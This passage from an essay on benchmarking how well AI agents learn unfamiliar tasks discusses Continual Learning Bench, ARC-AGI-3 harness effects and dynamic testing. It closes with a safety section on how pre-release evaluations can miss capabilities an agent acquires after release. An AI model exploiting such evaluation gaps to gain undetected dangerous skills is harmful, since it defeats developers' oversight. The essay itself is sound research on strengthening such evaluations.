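where $\Delta C_u$ is the useful structure that a system gains over some period and $W_{\text{diss}}$ is the energy it dissipates in gaining it. A system that has stopped learning has $\Delta C_u = 0$, which means "zero current acquisition efficiency, not zero intelligence". It keeps all the structure it built up before. A two-phase gain resembles $\Delta C_u$, and agentic capability depends heavily on the stock $C_u$.

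Of the two notepad agents in Continual Learning Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the larger normalised gain (18.2% against 7.8%), but GPT-5.4 had the higher normalised reward (8.0% against 3.5%), so an employer who chose by gain would pick the worse agent for these tasks.

Reward and gain usually align more closely than this. Across eight of the benchmark's 12 systems, including these two, they correlate at about 0.75. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the reward is the score with memory and the gain is that score minus a baseline. A high correlation therefore can't show that good agents are good learners.

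### Learning an unfamiliar game in few actions

One way around the problem is to choose tasks on which nobody starts as an expert. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It therefore measures how much experience a player needs with a game by counting the player's actions.

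To get a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Leaving out those who gave up makes the comparison slightly harder for AI.

GPT-6 Astra beat this baseline on 96.0% of levels, using 51.7% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but they no longer are.

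These results depended heavily on the harness. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction in long games. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
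|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Adapter but a large one with the standard harness, perhaps because a model that thinks longer before each move writes better notes. That doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The comparison with people used the Adapter, so it shows that Astra is more efficient than the median person when its reasoning is preserved, but it doesn't show whether this holds when Astra has only its notes.

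ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and it will report both scores. A person playing a game doesn't forget their reasoning between moves, which seems a good argument for the Adapter. The standard harness is still the better test of whether a model can select what is worth writing down. The choice of harness also matters when comparing models. OpenAI lists Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but mentions the changed harness only for Astra. If the other two used the standard harness, the fair comparison is with 62.7%.

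Counting actions has its own weaknesses as a measure of learning. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can try out many moves in its reasoning before acting, while a person with 90 minutes for about nine games may find it quicker to press a button and see what happens. A low count can also come from training on similar games, an effect that Chollet's definition would subtract. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related objection that the whole family of benchmarks may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle. ARC Prize itself says that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and it does not describe Astra as an AGI.

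ARC-AGI-3 also measures learning within a game. In one maze game, using a more powerful harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program for finding its way, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols as it encountered each. This is learning from experience by any ordinary standard, but it does not show whether anything from that game would help Astra in the next one. If Astra did not improve much with practice at EBR-bench, as the indirect evidence suggests, then an agent can be nearly perfect at mastering a new game and still gain little from playing a hard one repeatedly. "The ability to improve at unfamiliar work" would then be at least two abilities, and a single gain could measure only one of them.

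### Test, teach and test again

Psychologists have asked the same question about children. An ordinary intelligence test measures skills a child has already acquired, which depend on schooling and upbringing as well as potential. In dynamic testing, or dynamic assessment, the tester tests the child, teaches the child briefly and tests again, so that the change in score reflects how much the child can learn. Elena Grigorenko and Robert Sternberg reviewed the idea in 1998, and Hahm's *Dynamic Testing* summarises their reasons for it. Sternberg's *Context-Sensitive Cognitive and Educational Testing* (2017) includes it among four ways to reduce the unfair gap in scores between children from a dominant culture and others.

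Grigorenko and Sternberg thought the approach promising but its advantages unproven. Ten years later, Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies of whether such tests predict later achievement. They found that the tests predicted it better when every child got the same teaching than when the help depended on the child's answers, and better for pupils with disabilities than for pupils who were doing normally at school.

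Both findings plausibly apply to tests of agents. When feedback lists the steps an agent missed, as in Trainee-Bench, strong and weak agents receive different lessons, so their gains are hard to compare. The difference between groups of pupils suggests that a gain is most informative when the first score is a poor guide, as it may be for a child who has had bad schooling. A language model has read more than any child, so a low first score seldom means it had no chance to learn arithmetic, but it may well have had no chance to learn one company's supplier codes. A second test should add the most in cases like that.

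Whether a gain predicts anything beyond the first score is a question with an exact form. Let $L$ be an agent's score without memory, $G$ its gain, and $Y$ the quality of its later work. If a forecaster already knows $L$, then learning $G$ as well raises the share of the variation in $Y$ that the forecast explains by

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_{YG} - r_{YL}\,r_{LG})^2}{1 - r_{LG}^2}$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. With invented correlations, and $r_{YL} = 0.6$ in both rows:

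| Gain and later work ($r_{YG}$) | Gain and level ($r_{LG}$) | Extra variation explained |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 14% |

In the top row, gain adds nothing to a forecast that already includes the level, although it predicts later work fairly well by itself. In the bottom row, gain by itself seems almost useless because strong agents have little room to improve and so gain less. Its value shows only when the forecaster allows for the level. Testers therefore can't tell whether gain is worth measuring from its correlation with later work alone.

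A study of agents could follow the same plan as the studies of children. Researchers would measure a few dozen agents with and without memory on one benchmark. They would then put them all to work for several months on different jobs, such as bookkeeping and customer support, and have people who don't know the earlier scores judge the results. If the correlations matched those in the bottom row, the study would need about 35 agents for an 80% chance of detecting the contribution of gain, and more if many agents used the same model, because their results wouldn't be independent.

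Continual Learning Bench reports both gain and level for 12 systems, but not how the same systems performed in later jobs. Until someone has that information, it is a reasonable guess that gain predicts capability. It makes sense to report gain next to level, but it would be a mistake to rank agents by it.

### Abilities that appear after release

The argument also matters for safety, because a developer might take a low gain as a sign that an agent will stay as harmless as it was when tested. Epoch AI points out that a system that can learn unfamiliar tasks would be harder to check for dangerous capabilities before release, because it could acquire them afterwards.

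A low gain doesn't rule this out. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that an agent could or could not learn some dangerous skill in use. Suppose also that the test finds no gain for 95% of agents that can't learn it, and for 40% of those that can, because the practice was too short or the feedback too vague. After a flat result, the chance that the agent can learn the skill is

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.95} \approx 30\%$$

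That is lower than 50%, but still not very reassuring. The assumed 40% is not unreasonably large. In MetaClaw's simulated office, one agent showed no improvement at file jobs for four days and later passed all of them on some days.

An agent that doesn't improve with experience can still be dangerous if it is already highly capable. OpenAI places Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, based on what the model could do in tests before release, without needing to learn on the job.

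A defender of learning tests can reply that they at least put a limit on what an agent might become. This is right under conditions that a developer can state in advance:

- The harness in the test, including its memory, is at least as good as any that users will have.
- The agent gets at least as much practice as it could get after release, with feedback at least as helpful as a determined expert would give.
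- The tests cover the dangerous skill itself, since a flat score at a board game says little about chemistry.
- The developer repeats the whole course of practice enough times to rule out luck.

The last condition has a simple formula. If an agent fails at the dangerous task after each of $n$ separate courses of practice, the developer can be 95% confident that its true success rate is no higher than

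$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 60 courses, this is about 5%. Sixty attempts after a single course would not be a substitute, because one bad early note could spoil all of them, and another copy of the agent might not write that note.

The condition on practice is hard to meet for an agent that runs for years, but a developer can make it easier by limiting the agent instead of extending the test. If the software deletes an agent's notes after 30 days, and users cannot save and reload them, the test needs only 30 days of practice. This does not work for an agent whose weights change in use.

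The condition on the harness can fail even if the model never changes. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a feature in Codex that lets the model keep notes when its context fills up and search everything that came before. The feature was experimental at first, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. A limit measured with the old memory would no longer apply to users with the new one, so a developer who relies on such a limit has to repeat the test whenever the memory improves.
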